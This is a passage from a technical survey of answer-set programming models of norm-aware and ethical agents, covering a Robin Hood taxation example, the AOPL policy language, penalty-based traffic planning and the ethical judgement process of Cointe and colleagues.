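The program can now handle the witness's report. It moves Paul's coin to the treasury and derives a violation, identifying the action and the time. One can trace the violation to Paul's poverty, which begins to explain it.

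The guarantee is lost, however, because these two lines don't prevent a planner from taxing Paul. Adding the constraint `:- violation(X,T)` restores it for planning. The modeller can omit the constraint when using the program to evaluate past actions, so the same rule serves both purposes. In an emergency, the modeller can replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the planner breaks the rule only when the alternatives are worse.

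### As a test on effects

The agent in the model of Wyner and colleagues, which takes only actions whose added facts suit its values, applies such a test. It has a weight for each value, which acts as a threshold, and a weight for each fact with respect to each value. A fact p passes if there is no value v for which

weight(v, p) < weight(v).

In their example, an agent has a threshold of 1 for one value, such as privacy, and 2 for another, such as law enforcement. A fact p₁ with weights 2 and 1 fails because its surplus on the first value cannot make up for its shortfall on the second. A fact with weights 2 and 2 passes. The approach is a form of satisficing consequentialism, which requires results that are good enough rather than the best.

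In this example, the agent's goal is a fact p₄. One available action adds only p₄, and a second adds both p₄ and p₁. A standard planner could use either, but the value test removes the second. Wyner and colleagues checked this in a small Prolog program, where adding the second action produced no new plans.

For the sheriff, "Robin is poor" would have too low a weight on welfare, so a plan could not include a tax that takes Robin from 10 coins to 8. When Robin has 20 coins, the same tax leaves him with 16 and is allowed. The modeller never has to mention taxing, and the test would also stop a fine or a toll that ruined him. The test would not protect Paul, who was already poor. To protect him, the modeller would have to give the tax an extra effect, such as "a poor man has paid tax", and assign it a low weight. But the supposed test of consequences would then include the original prohibition,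 restated as an effect.

The guarantee depends on the list of effects and weights. A fact with an indeterminate weight, written `?`, always passes the test. If a tax on grain closes the mill and nobody has considered how a closed mill affects welfare, the tax enters the plan. When the test rejects an action, a rule in the Prolog program identifies the fact and the value on which it failed. The test does not rank bad options. If every way of filling the treasury makes someone poor, the agent has no plan, just as it would if a precondition could not be met. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice of a "suboptimal" action to future work.

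### Physical ability, institutional power and permission

"The sheriff can tax Prince John" may mean that the sheriff is strong enough to take the coins, that his taking them would count as a tax, or that he is allowed to take them. The second meaning describes institutional power. Jones and Sergot formalized it in 1996 using a special conditional for "counts as". Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich illustrate this account in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* with a department where a secretary's signature counts as the employer's.

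The rules for taxing in the coin program put the collector's office into the precondition, which mixes physical ability with power. The following rules separate them:

```
agent(sheriff).
possible(take(A,B,N),T) :- agent(A), agent(B), A!=B,
                           coins(B,M,T), N=1..M.
counts_as(take(A,B,N),tax,T) :- occurs(take(A,B,N),T),
                                collector(A), liable(B),
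                                coins(B,M,T), N=M*20/100.
```

Anyone can take coins from a person who has them, but the taking counts as a tax only when a collector takes the right amount from a liable person. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, also separate what an act causes from what it counts as, and they include the role in which the agent acts. When a sheriff collects a tax, he physically moves the coins, and this counts as taxation because he is acting as sheriff.

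| Case | Able to take the coins | Power to tax | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheriff taxes Prince John | yes | yes | yes |
| The sheriff taxes Paul | yes | yes | no |
| Robin takes 20 coins from Prince John | yes | no | no |
| The sheriff, in bed with a broken leg, would like to tax Prince John | no | yes | yes |

Systems without a separate notion of power get the second row wrong. The sheriff does wrong, but the tax is valid, so Paul has paid what he owed and the coin belongs to the treasury. Sileno and colleagues cite a real case of this kind from canon law, in which a priest who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but is no longer allowed to use them.

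A legislator who wanted to protect Paul more firmly could also take away the sheriff's power to tax him, by adding `not poor(B,T)` to the rule for `counts_as`. The sheriff could still take Paul's coin, but that would be theft rather than a tax, and Paul could demand the coin back. So "do not tax the poor" can also be a limit on power that makes the forbidden tax void.

An institution can classify an act without giving anyone a power. *Legal Power*, an article in legal theory, observes that theft depends on the institution of ownership, yet nobody has the legal power to steal. If a modeller read every `counts_as` rule as granting a power, a rule that classified Robin's taking as theft would wrongly give him one. Permission often involves no power either. For example, someone who is allowed to smoke doesn't need to hold an office to do it.

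According to Sileno and colleagues, computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing. When a database grants a user a privilege, for instance, it both enables and authorises the operation. Power and permission can differ in digital markets, where a fraud may consist of transactions that the system accepts one by one. The infrastructure makes the whole scheme possible even though it is prohibited, and the operators usually recognise it only afterwards.

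Sileno and colleagues also try to derive why an institution creates powers. They model the institution as a single agent with desires. Under one rule, the institution desires an action if it would cause a desired condition that does not yet hold. Under a matching rule, an action is undesired if it would cause an undesired condition. Both rules apply to the tax on Robin, since it would fill the treasury and make him poor. The conclusions are only prima facie duties, which are reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and the rules do not determine which one prevails.

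### AOPL, a language for policies

A single permission rule is easy to write in ASP. Real policies have exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, and Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, designed a language for them. AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, is an addition to an action language such as those in the previous section. An AOPL policy determines which of the possible actions an agent may or must perform in each state. It has four basic statements:

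| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permitted(e) if cond` | permission to do e |
| `¬permitted(e) if cond` | prohibition of e |
| `obl(h) if cond` | obligation to do h |
| `¬obl(h) if cond` | dispensation from h |

Here e is a single action, `cond` is a set of conditions on the state, and h is an action or its negation, so that `obl(¬e)` is a duty to refrain from e. In this form the statements are strict. Each also has a default version, which has a label d and allows exceptions:

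`d: normally permitted(e) if cond`

A strict rule overrides any default that conflicts with it. The modeller can also give default d1 priority over default d2 by writing `prefer(d1,d2)`, which disables d2 whenever d1's condition holds.

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) repeats an example from Gelfond and Lobo. A military officer is not allowed to command a mission that he authorised, but a colonel is. If both rules are strict, the policy contradicts itself as soon as a colonel authorises a mission, and its translation into ASP has no answer set. Gelfond and Lobo make both rules defaults and give priority to the one about colonels. A third rule, that a military observer can never authorise a mission, stays strict.

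A small tax policy, again an illustration, might look like this:

```
d1(B): normally permitted(tax(sheriff,B)) if landowner(B)
d2(B): normally ¬permitted(tax(sheriff,B)) if poor(B)
       prefer(d2(B),d1(B))
       obl(give_receipt(sheriff,B)) if taxed(B), ¬has_receipt(B)
```

The sheriff may normally tax landowners, he may normally not tax the poor, and poverty takes priority over land. After a tax, he must give a receipt. AOPL gets its meaning from a translation into ASP, and the first three lines become:

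```
permitted(tax(sheriff,B))  :- landowner(B), not ab(d1(B)),
                              not -permitted(tax(sheriff,B)).
-permitted(tax(sheriff,B)) :- poor(B), not ab(d2(B)),
                              not permitted(tax(sheriff,B)).
ab(d1(B)) :- poor(B).
```

The predicate `ab`, for "abnormal", marks an exception to a default. Suppose that Prince John is a rich landowner, Paul is poor but owns a cabbage patch, and Robin has 20 coins and no land. All three are liable, so the sheriff has the power to tax each of them. An event in AOPL is a pair of a state and an action, and the policy classifies the three events as follows:

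| Event | What the policy entails | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on Prince John | `permitted` | strongly compliant |
| Tax on Paul | `¬permitted` | non-compliant |
| Tax on Robin | neither | underspecified |

For Paul, both defaults apply at first. His poverty makes `ab(d1(paul))` true, which disables the permission and leaves the prohibition. Without the `prefer` line, each default would block the other. The program would have two answer sets, one with the permission and one with the prohibition, and the event would belong to none of the three classes. For Robin, neither default applies, and the policy has no rule about outlaws without land. Gelfond and Lobo also define a broader class, weakly compliant, for events that the policy does not prohibit. This class includes the taxes on both Prince John and Robin.

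The test for obligations is simpler. An event complies if the agent does everything the policy obliges it to do in that state and nothing it is obliged to refrain from. If the sheriff taxes the prince and rides off without writing a receipt, taxing him is strongly compliant, but riding off violates an obligation.

The definitions have some gaps. An agent can do several things at once, and this compound action is non-compliant only if the policy prohibits every part of it. If a sheriff taxed the prince and Paul in the same step, his action would therefore fall into no class. Also, `¬permitted(e)` does not imply `obl(¬e)`, although the modeller can add rules that make them equivalent. A policy can also oblige an agent to do something the same policy prohibits, which is one of several faults that Inclezan's program is designed to find.

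Exceptions offer one way to deal with emergencies. The modeller can add a default that permits taxing anyone during a siege and prefer it to d2:

```
d3(B): normally permitted(tax(sheriff,B)) if siege
       prefer(d3(B),d2(B))
```

Taxing Paul during a siege is then strongly compliant and breaks no rule. This works for emergencies that the modeller foresaw, but in unforeseen ones the agent needs a way to break a rule that still applies.

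### Penalties: choosing the least bad violation

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, extend AOPL with penalties for this purpose. Every rule gets a label, including the strict ones, and a new kind of statement attaches a number of points to a prohibition or an obligation:

`penalty(r,p) if cond`

The agent incurs p penalty points at each time step in which rule r applies and the agent does not comply with it. Noncompliance covers doing something prohibited, failing to do something obligatory, and doing something the agent is obligated to refrain from. A strict rule, unlike a default, has no exceptions, but the agent can violate either kind if it accepts the penalty.

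Tummala and Inclezan start with a scale from 1 to 3 and try it out in a simplified city, the Traffic Norms domain. It has fourteen locations, traffic lights, a stop sign, "do not enter" signs, pedestrians and a school bus. The agent is a self-driving car that chooses a route and a speed for each stretch of road. Its policy has eleven rules, of which these carry penalties:

| Violation | Points |
|---|---|
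| Speeding, where the limit is under 55 mph | 1 if less than 10 mph over, 2 if 10–19 over, 3 if 20 or more over |
| Speeding, where the limit is 55 mph or higher | 2 if 10–19 mph over, 3 if 20 or more over |
| Rolling over a stop sign | 2 |
| Entering a "do not enter" road | 3 |
| Crossing on a red light | 3 |
| Moving when a school bus has stopped | 3, later 50 |
| Not stopping for pedestrians | 3, later 50 |

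In the first row, the rule tolerates up to 5 mph over the limit.

The planner adds up each plan's penalties and time. A stretch of road takes 5 units of time above 55 mph, 10 units between 36 and 55 mph, and 15 units at lower speeds, while a stop takes 2. In emergency mode the planner minimises time first and penalties second, and in non-emergency mode it reverses the order. On one trip, the emergency plan has four drives, including one into a forbidden street and two at 85 mph. It incurs 15 penalty points and takes 30 units of time. The non-emergency plan follows a longer route and includes a wait for the school bus. It incurs no penalty points and takes 67 units of time.

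Adding up penalty points can give odd results. In the sheriff's policy, suppose the penalty is 3 points for taxing a poor man and 1 point for a missing receipt. The sheriff incurs that 1 point again at every step until he writes the receipt, so writing it four steps late adds more points than taxing Paul. Tummala and Inclezan found a more serious version of this problem. When the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians was 3 points, a planner could accept running someone over to save time. They raised the penalties for the rules about pedestrians and school buses to 50 points and added a constraint that rules out any plan with such a penalty. This makes these rules hard prohibitions again, so the planner will find no plan if every route breaks one. For dilemmas like the trolley problem, where every option harms someone, they suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimise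 these high penalties before anything else.

A 2023 framework by Harders and Inclezan, used here for comparison, had three behaviour modes. A Safe agent never breaks a rule and maximises the share of its actions that the policy explicitly permits. A Normal agent also breaks no rules but prioritises a short plan. A Risky agent ignores the policy and takes the shortest plan. For one trip, a Risky agent would be indifferent between three four-step plans: (1) driving past pedestrians without stopping, (2) entering a forbidden street and then doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, and (3) entering the same street but keeping to 45 mph. With penalties, the third plan scores 3 points better than the second, and the constraint excludes the first.

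Tummala and Inclezan ran both frameworks on thirteen traffic scenarios and on fourteen scenarios from an older test, the Rooms domain, in which an agent finds its way through nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. The agent's rules include using a key before a badge, using the badge at most three times, and normally staying out of burning rooms unless it has protective equipment.

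In the Rooms domain, the plans had the same lengths in both frameworks. In six of the thirteen traffic scenarios, the Risky plan was shorter than the penalty-based emergency plan because the penalty-based agent stops for people. In one of these scenarios, the Risky agent drives past pedestrians at a crossing, while the penalty-based agent stops. The Normal agent sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, since speed does not affect the number of steps, while the penalty-based non-emergency agent kept close to the limit.

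These are real improvements, but the only evidence that the plans are better comes from comparisons like these, with no independent measure of quality. The crossing example also shows a weakness in the penalty scale. Before it stops for the pedestrians, the penalty-based agent approaches them at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone, while the Risky agent drives that stretch at 65. Both speeds carry a 3-point penalty because they are at least 20 mph over the limit, and both take 5 units of time, so the agent has no reason to prefer the slower one. A finer scale for speeding would help, and Tummala and Inclezan intend to work on the penalties with ethics experts.

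The run times went in opposite directions in the two domains:

| Scenarios | Penalties, original version | Penalties, improved version | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (14) | 0.15–0.42 s | not reported | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic, 6 speeds (10) | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic, 11 speeds (3) | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

Tummala and Inclezan attribute the gain in the Rooms domain to the new framework's simpler measures, since the older framework has to compute percentages of compliant actions. In traffic, the new planner also has to find the best speed for every stretch, and each additional speed enlarges the search. Separating possible from permitted actions reduces computing time here, because the improved version skips any rule about an action that the agent cannot physically perform at that moment, such as stopping at a place where it isn't. These are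 still toy problems, with plans of at most six steps in the new framework, and a real city would need a much faster method.

### Changing the agent's attitude to norms

Penalties let the agent weigh one violation against another. A cruder way to handle an emergency is for a human controller to change how strictly the agent follows norms in general. The policy-aware agents in Meyer and Inclezan's *APIA* (2021) already had several behaviour modes. Glaze and Inclezan's *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) lets the controller switch the agent between Safe, Normal and Risky modes in the middle of a plan.

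Their example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations, each with a low, medium or high risk. Its goal is to collect gold, silver and iron, and a norm requires it to collect them in that order. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones, and in Risky mode it may enter any location and collect the ores in any order. In one scenario, the Safe plan takes 14 steps, the Normal plan 12 and the Risky plan 7. If the robot starts in Safe mode and the controller switches it to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7, it finishes in 10 steps. It still collects the ores in the required order, because only the iron is left when the norm stops applying.

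At each switch, a Python program records what has happened so far as facts and has the ASP solver plan the rest under the new mode. This roughly doubles the computing time in the Rooms domain, from about 7–9 seconds to 13–16. The planner does not account for future switches, which would be a problem if the current mode made the whole goal unreachable. Glaze and Inclezan therefore divide the goal into subgoals. A Safe robot that cannot reach the silver collects the gold and waits, then continues if the controller relaxes the mode.

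They also had to decide how to treat earlier actions that the new mode would forbid. Their program checks each action against the mode in force when the robot performed it, just as new laws usually do not apply to old conduct. If the sheriff were such a robot and his controller set him to Risky during a siege, taxing Paul in that period would not count against him once he returned to Safe mode. Whoever changed the setting would be responsible for the tax, so a record of the sheriff's conduct would have to include the mode changes as well as the taxes.

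## Judging a single action: values, moral rules and ethical principles

A policy may permit several actions without giving a reason to prefer one of them. In the 2016 program, Robin Hood can take eleven actions: give to any of five people, rob any of four, court Marian or wait. He chooses among them using a procedure that Cointe and colleagues call the ethical judgement process.

### The four stages

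The process consists of four smaller processes and a shared vocabulary:

EJP = ⟨AP, EP, GP, RP, O⟩

O contains the names of moral values, such as generosity, and of moral valuations, such as "moral" and "immoral". The other four run in order:

| Stage | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (AP) | ⟨B, D, SA⟩ | the agent's beliefs B and desires D |
| Evaluation (EP) | ⟨A, A_d, A_c, DE, CE⟩ | desirable actions A_d and possible actions A_c |
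| Goodness (GP) | ⟨VS, MR, A_m, ME⟩ | moral actions A_m |
| Rightness (RP) | ⟨P, ≻ₑ, A_r, EE, J⟩ | right actions A_r |

The functions SA, DE, CE, ME, EE and J compute the results. The modeller supplies the rest: the action descriptions A, the value supports VS, the moral rules MR, the ethical principles P and the agent's preferences among principles, written ≻ₑ.

The program has no working awareness stage, so the modeller types in Robin's beliefs, including that Paul is the only poor agent and that Marian is unmarried. The evaluation stage then finds the eleven possible actions, of which Robin desires three: robbing Prince John, robbing Peter (who is also rich) and courting Marian. The goodness stage finds only one moral action, giving to Paul, which Robin doesn't desire. Since no action is both desired and moral, the choice depends on the rightness stage.

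### Value supports and moral rules

A value support links an action, in a given situation, to a moral value. It is a pair ⟨s, v⟩, where v is the value and s = ⟨a, w⟩ combines an action a with a situation w. For example, "giving to a poor agent is generous" becomes

⟨⟨give(α), {poor(α)}⟩, generosity⟩

Value supports can also be negative. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier apply the same model to software that trades shares. They represent "buying a share whose price fluctuates too much is not careful" as a support for ¬carefulness.

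A moral rule attaches a valuation to an action or a value. It is a triple ⟨w, o, m⟩, where w is the situation, o = ⟨a, v⟩ names an action, a value or both, and m is the valuation. Here are two rules for Robin, with an underscore for "any":

⟨{poor(α)}, ⟨_, generosity⟩, moral⟩

⟨{poor(α)}, ⟨tax(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

The first is a rule of virtue ethics and the second is deontological. A consequentialist rule might be "an action that makes a poor person rich is moral". The downloadable version of the program has examples of all three kinds, but the 2016 paper prints only the virtue example:

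```
generous(A,give,B) :- A!=B, agent(A), agent(B).
moral(robin_hood,A,X,B) :-
    generous(A,X,B), poor(B), action(X).
```

This code moves the poverty condition from the value support to the moral rule, so a gift to Prince John is generous but not moral. The first argument of `moral` is the agent whose morals apply and the second is the agent who acts, so Robin's morals can also apply to Little John's gifts.

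The program's output includes `-moralAction(robin_hood,tax,paul)`, meaning it is not moral for Robin to tax Paul. The printed moral rule can only derive that an action is moral, so the full program must contain another rule, perhaps that an ungenerous act towards a poor person is immoral. Such a rule would also explain why robbing the prince counts as ungenerous but not as immoral.

The paper's table of Robin's options has no row for taxing, so the program judges the morality of an act that Robin apparently cannot perform. The program deliberately computes goodness and possibility separately, and an action can be moral even if the agent neither desires it nor can do it. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) gives the example of saving the world.

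The 2017 article also distinguishes an "amoral" action, which is morally neutral, from one about which the agent has no moral knowledge. The printed Robin Hood code doesn't make this distinction. It gives waiting no moral label, and the principles below treat any unlabelled action as not immoral, including an atrocity that the modeller forgot to label.

### Six principles and a ranking

An ethical principle is a function that takes an action, together with the agent's abilities, desires and morals, and returns ⊤ (right) or ⊥ (wrong). The program has six principles, which Cointe and colleagues call naive. The paper prints the code for only one, perfAct. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, describe the others in words:

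| Principle | An action passes if it is possible and |
|---|---|
| perfAct | desired and moral, and neither undesirable nor immoral |
| dutNR | moral, not desired and not immoral |
| desNR | desired and not immoral |
| dutFst | moral and not immoral |
| nR | neither undesirable nor immoral |
| desFst | desired |

The last entry differs from their wording, which covers any possible action that is "not undesirable". Under that wording, waiting would pass desFst, but it fails in their table. They also refer to actions with no immoral consequences, whereas the code for perfAct checks only the action's own label.

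The evaluation function EE applies every principle to every action. These are six of the eleven rows:

| Action | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Rob Prince John | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Court Marian | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Give to Marian | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| Rob Marian | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
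| Wait | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

Robbing Peter has the same row as robbing the prince, and the other four actions have the same row as waiting, so the principles sort the eleven actions into only three groups. Giving Marian money, taking hers and leaving her alone all get the same evaluation.

The preference relation ≻ₑ is a set of pairs of principles, such as (perfAct, dutNR). For Robin, the modeller enters five pairs and a rule for transitivity, which together give the ranking

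perfAct ≻ dutNR ≻ desNR ≻ dutFst ≻ nR ≻ desFst

As Boissier and colleagues explain it, Robin likes a perfect act best. Failing that, he would rather have no regrets about his morals or desires than merely satisfy his morals. Two rules then compute the judgement, shown here with longer variable names:

```
existBetter(P1,Agent,Act,Target) :-
    ethPrinciple(P1,Agent,Act,Target),
    prefEthics(Agent,P2,P1),
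    ethPrinciple(P2,Agent,OtherAct,OtherTarget).
ethicalJudgment(P1,Agent,Act,Target) :-
    ethPrinciple(P1,Agent,Act,Target),
    not existBetter(P1,Agent,Act,Target).
```

No action passes perfAct. Giving to Paul passes dutNR, and only perfAct ranks above dutNR, so no action is better and giving to Paul is right. Robbing the prince passes desNR, but it is not right because giving to Paul passes dutNR, which ranks higher. In effect, the solver finds the highest-ranked principle that any action passes and returns all the actions that pass it.

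Some principles in Robin's ranking have little or no effect on which action Robin chooses. Every action that passes dutFst also passes perfAct or dutNR, at least as the principles are worded, and Robin ranks both higher. Robin could act on an immoral desire through desFst only if no action passed nR. This should rarely happen, because Robin can nearly always wait, and waiting passes nR.

The six principles have 720 possible rankings. Since perfAct rejects everything in this situation, the verdict depends on which of the other five comes first:

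| First of the five | Rankings | Right actions |
|---|---|---|
| dutNR or dutFst | 288 | give to Paul |
| desNR or desFst | 288 | rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |
| nR | 144 | all eleven |

Robin's moral rules are the same in all 720 rankings. The process gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another, and its designers don't claim that it does. Their slides on the trading software, *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), treat morals and ethics as subjective parameters that designers with different opinions can set differently.

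### Changing one thing at a time

Small changes to Robin's program have the following results, if we assume that anyone can steal from a person who is not poor:

| Change | Deciding principle | Right actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | dutNR | give to Paul |
| Robin desires that Paul be rich | perfAct | give to Paul |
| Marian is poor too | dutNR | give to Paul, give to Marian |
| Robin is poor | desNR | rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |
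| Paul is rich | desNR | rob Prince John, rob Peter, rob Paul, court Marian |
| The pair (dutNR, desNR) is missing | dutNR and desNR | give to Paul, rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |

In the second row the verdict stays the same but the explanation changes, because Robin now wants to do what he considers moral. The third row shows the effect of a model without degrees of desire, capability or rightness. If Paul is starving and Marian is merely short of money, both gifts satisfy the same principles, and the program can't rank the more urgent one higher. Cointe and colleagues described this as a limit and planned to add quantitative evaluations.

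When Robin is poor, giving to Paul is still moral but no longer possible, so his choice depends on his desires. Because the model evaluates each action separately, the fact that the robbery makes a later gift possible does not count in its favor.

In the last row, neither principle ranks above the other, so each contributes its own actions. The 2016 model allows such partial rankings, but the 2017 article requires a complete ranking.

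Several rows end with more than one right action. Cointe and colleagues call this a dilemma and suggest breaking the tie by comparing the tied actions on the next principle in the ranking, and so on down the ranking. This would resolve the last row in favour of robbery and courtship if the modeller put desNR first. No ranking can break the tie between robbing the prince and courting Marian, because their rows are identical.

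A second version of the example shows why an agent needs several principles. In Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Building ethical collectives*, Robin desires to court Marian and to give to the poor. He considers it moral to give to the poor and immoral to tax or rob them. His only principle is that an action is right if and only if it is possible, desired and moral according to at least one rule. He can either give to a poor peasant or court Marian. Here are the verdicts under that principle and under the ranking of six:

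| Situation | Single principle | Ranking of six |
|---|---|---|
| As described | give | give (perfAct) |
| Robin has no desire to give | nothing | give (dutNR) |
| Robin doesn't know the peasant is poor | nothing | court Marian (desNR) |
| Giving is impossible | nothing | court Marian (desNR) |

Boissier and colleagues describe the second and third cases as dilemmas, which a set of principles could resolve. For the fourth, they write that courting Marian becomes ethical once giving is impossible. Their single principle doesn't support this, since no moral rule favours courting her. The conclusion requires a weaker fallback principle, such as desNR.

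### Actions that are both moral and immoral

The code for perfAct requires that an action be moral and also that the program not derive `-moralAction` for it. The second condition has no effect, because an ASP program that derives both `moralAction` and `-moralAction` for the same action has no answer set. If the program derived both for a gift, because it is generous but reckless, Robin would get no verdict on any action, even waiting. The same happens if an action is both desirable and undesirable, which the 2017 article expressly allows because an agent might want to do something but not want its effects.

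The trading software avoids the problem by storing "moral" and "immoral" as separate labels, so an action can have both. Trading shares in EDF, a producer of nuclear energy, gets both labels because it supports the fight against climate change but conflicts with the promotion of renewable energy, and both values fall under "environment". The trade fails perfectAct and desireNR, the counterparts of perfAct and desNR, because both exclude immoral actions.

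Cointe and colleagues tested this on a simulated market with four companies' shares. Ten agents used the ethical judgement process, ten simply speculated and fifty traded at random. In ten thirty-minute simulations, none of the reported trades were in EDF. Nearly half were in Legrand, which had an environmental label, and only Legrand trades passed perfectAct. The EDF result confirms that the agents follow their rules. The Legrand figure is harder to interpret, because the article gives no breakdown of the speculators' trades and prices may also have favoured Legrand.

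The trading software also has a different version of `existBetter`, in which the rival action must pass a higher-ranked principle and also fail the lower-ranked one. This seems to be a mistake. All eleven of Robin's actions pass nR, so no rival could fail it, and all eleven would count as right under the new rule. On the market, every trade that passes perfectAct also passes desireNR, so a possible perfect trade in Legrand can't rule out a trade in a company without a label. Yet according to the article, agents choose such companies only when no more ethical investment is possible, which is the result the 2016 rule would have given.

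### Labels attached to names

In the printed virtue example, the effects of an action matter only for whether someone desires it. Its moral label comes from its name. To see what follows, suppose the modeller adds a second word for giving:

```
action(donate).
condition(donate,A,B) :- condition(give,A,B).
consequence(donate,A,B,Fact,C) :- consequence(give,A,B,Fact,C).
```

Donating has the same preconditions and effects as giving, but no rule makes it count as generous. If Robin donates to Paul, the action therefore passes only nR, whereas giving to Paul would be right.

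The opposite test keeps the name and reverses the effects, so that "giving" makes the giver rich and the receiver poor. "Giving" to Paul would still count as generous, moral and right, although it would make him poor. Only the verdicts about desires would change. Prince John, who desires to be rich, would desire to "give" to everyone.

One repair is to derive generosity from the effects:

```
generous(A,X,B) :- A!=B,
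    consequence(X,A,B,rich,B),
    consequence(X,A,B,poor,A).
```

If this replaces the old rule for `give`, donating counts as generous and the reversed version of giving does not. But paying a ransom also makes one person poor and another rich, so it would count as generous too. A rich man who can give without becoming poor would not count as generous. The modeller would have to represent whether the payer acts freely, and replace `poor` with some measure of how much he gives up.

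A consequentialist moral rule, such as the one about making a poor person rich, would not refer to generosity and would give the same verdict whatever the act was called. But the encoding still needs some information about the kind of act to distinguish a theft from a tax. The formal model allows either approach, so whether renaming an act changes its moral status depends on how the modeller writes the value supports and moral rules.

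### Why separate the good from the right?

Earlier logic programs for ethics usually formalised one principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, and took the theory of the good as given. Cointe and colleagues object that such a program can evaluate an option against only one principle. Splitting an agent's ethics into parts also makes the agent easier to configure for people who are not AI specialists, and lets agents with different ethics compare their ethics part by part.

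The 2018 version gives an example of a difference in one part. Little John considers it immoral to rob the poor, while Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral. We can add the friar's rule to Robin's program and combine it with two rankings, Robin's own and one in which desNR and dutNR change places:

| Moral rules | Robin's ranking | desNR before dutNR |
|---|---|---|
| Robin's | give to Paul | rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |
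| Robin's, plus "all stealing is immoral" | give to Paul | court Marian |

The two agents in the left column disagree about theft but do the same thing. The agents in the top row have the same morals but act differently because they rank the principles differently. If an agent knows another's rules and ranking, it can tell which part they disagree on. It can also replace some of its own beliefs, rules or principles with the other's and run the process again. An agent can judge another's behaviour without any of this information, too. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* uses such judgements to compute how far one agent should trust another.

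The rightness stage is less developed. A theory of the right ranks an action against the alternatives. In the 2017 article's example, an orphan's theft of an apple stops being right if the orphan can get the apple honestly. The judgement rule captures this dependence on alternatives, but the six principles only combine desires with moral labels, and none weighs benefits against harms. Cointe and colleagues wrote in 2016 that principles needed more precise definitions to capture philosophers' theories, and Boissier and colleagues still called them "abstract functions" two years later. The model can accommodate more demanding tests, such as the doctrine of double effect, but applying such a test requires knowing which effects an agent intends and which it uses as a means, and the Robin Hood encoding records neither.

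## Judging what other agents have done

Robin can also judge something Little John has already done by running the judgement process as if he were choosing for himself, then checking whether Little John's act is among the results. Cointe and colleagues describe two such checks, one against the right actions and one against the moral actions, so an act can pass one and fail the other. They compare judging others this way to the human ability to put oneself in another's place. The verdict depends on whose beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles go into the process.

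### How much the judge knows

In *blind* judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did and uses its own data for everything else. In *fully informed* judgement, it replaces all its data with the other agent's. *Partially informed* judgement, of which there are three kinds, replaces some of the data:

| Judgement | Data taken from the other agent | What the verdict shows |
|---|---|---|
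| Blind | none | whether the judge would have done the same |
| Partial: situation known | beliefs, desires, available actions | whether the judge would have done the same in the other's position |
| Partial: theory of the good known | value supports, moral rules, available actions | whether the act is right by the other's morals |
| Partial: theory of the right known | ethical principles and their ranking | whether the act is right if one weighs morals and desires as the other does |
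| Full | all of these | whether the other followed its own ethics |

The third row includes the available actions because moral rules can refer to specific actions that may not be on the judge's own list. This kind of judgement suits agents with special duties. In the 2017 article, Cointe and colleagues give the example of a non-doctor who judges a doctor by the code of medical ethics. They recommend full judgement for checking whether an agent follows the ethics it has publicly declared.

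All five assume that the agents share a vocabulary of moral values and valuations. Robin and Little John may disagree about which acts are generous, but both must have the value "generosity".

### Little John's gift to Peter

In the 2016 program, the modeller records Little John's act as a fact, and two rules judge him. Here they are with longer variable names:

```
done(little_john,give,peter).

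blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Agent) :-
    ethicalJudgment(_,Judge,Act,Target),
    done(Agent,Act,Target), Judge!=Agent.
blindJudgment(Judge,unethical,Agent) :-
    not blindJudgment(Judge,ethical,Agent),
    agent(Judge), agent(Agent),
    done(Agent,_,_), Judge!=Agent.
```

Under the first rule, an agent is ethical if he did something that would be right for the judge, and under the second, he is unethical if he did anything else. Robin believes that Peter is rich, and Robin's only right action is giving to Paul. Little John's gift does not match that action, so Robin judges him unethical.

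Little John, however, believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. If Robin's program uses these beliefs instead of Robin's, giving to Peter becomes moral and passes dutNR, the principle for moral acts that the agent does not desire. Robin now judges Little John ethical, although Robin's own moral rules and ranking have not changed. Little John's beliefs can also count against him. If he had given to Paul, he would have passed blind judgement but failed judgement by his own beliefs, because he thought Paul was rich. The program does not check whether his beliefs are true or justified.

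The two men disagree only about who is poor. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ethics and autonomous agents* that a blind verdict cannot show this, because an act may fail when the two agents differ about the situation, the good or the right.

### Unethical by default

Robin judges giving to Peter more harshly in his blind verdict than when he considers doing it himself. As his own action, it passes nR, which means that it is neither undesirable nor immoral, but he would not choose it because giving to Paul is better. In the blind verdict, the second rule makes the action unethical because it is not the best choice.

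Comparing other people's acts with the judge's own options also has some strange results:

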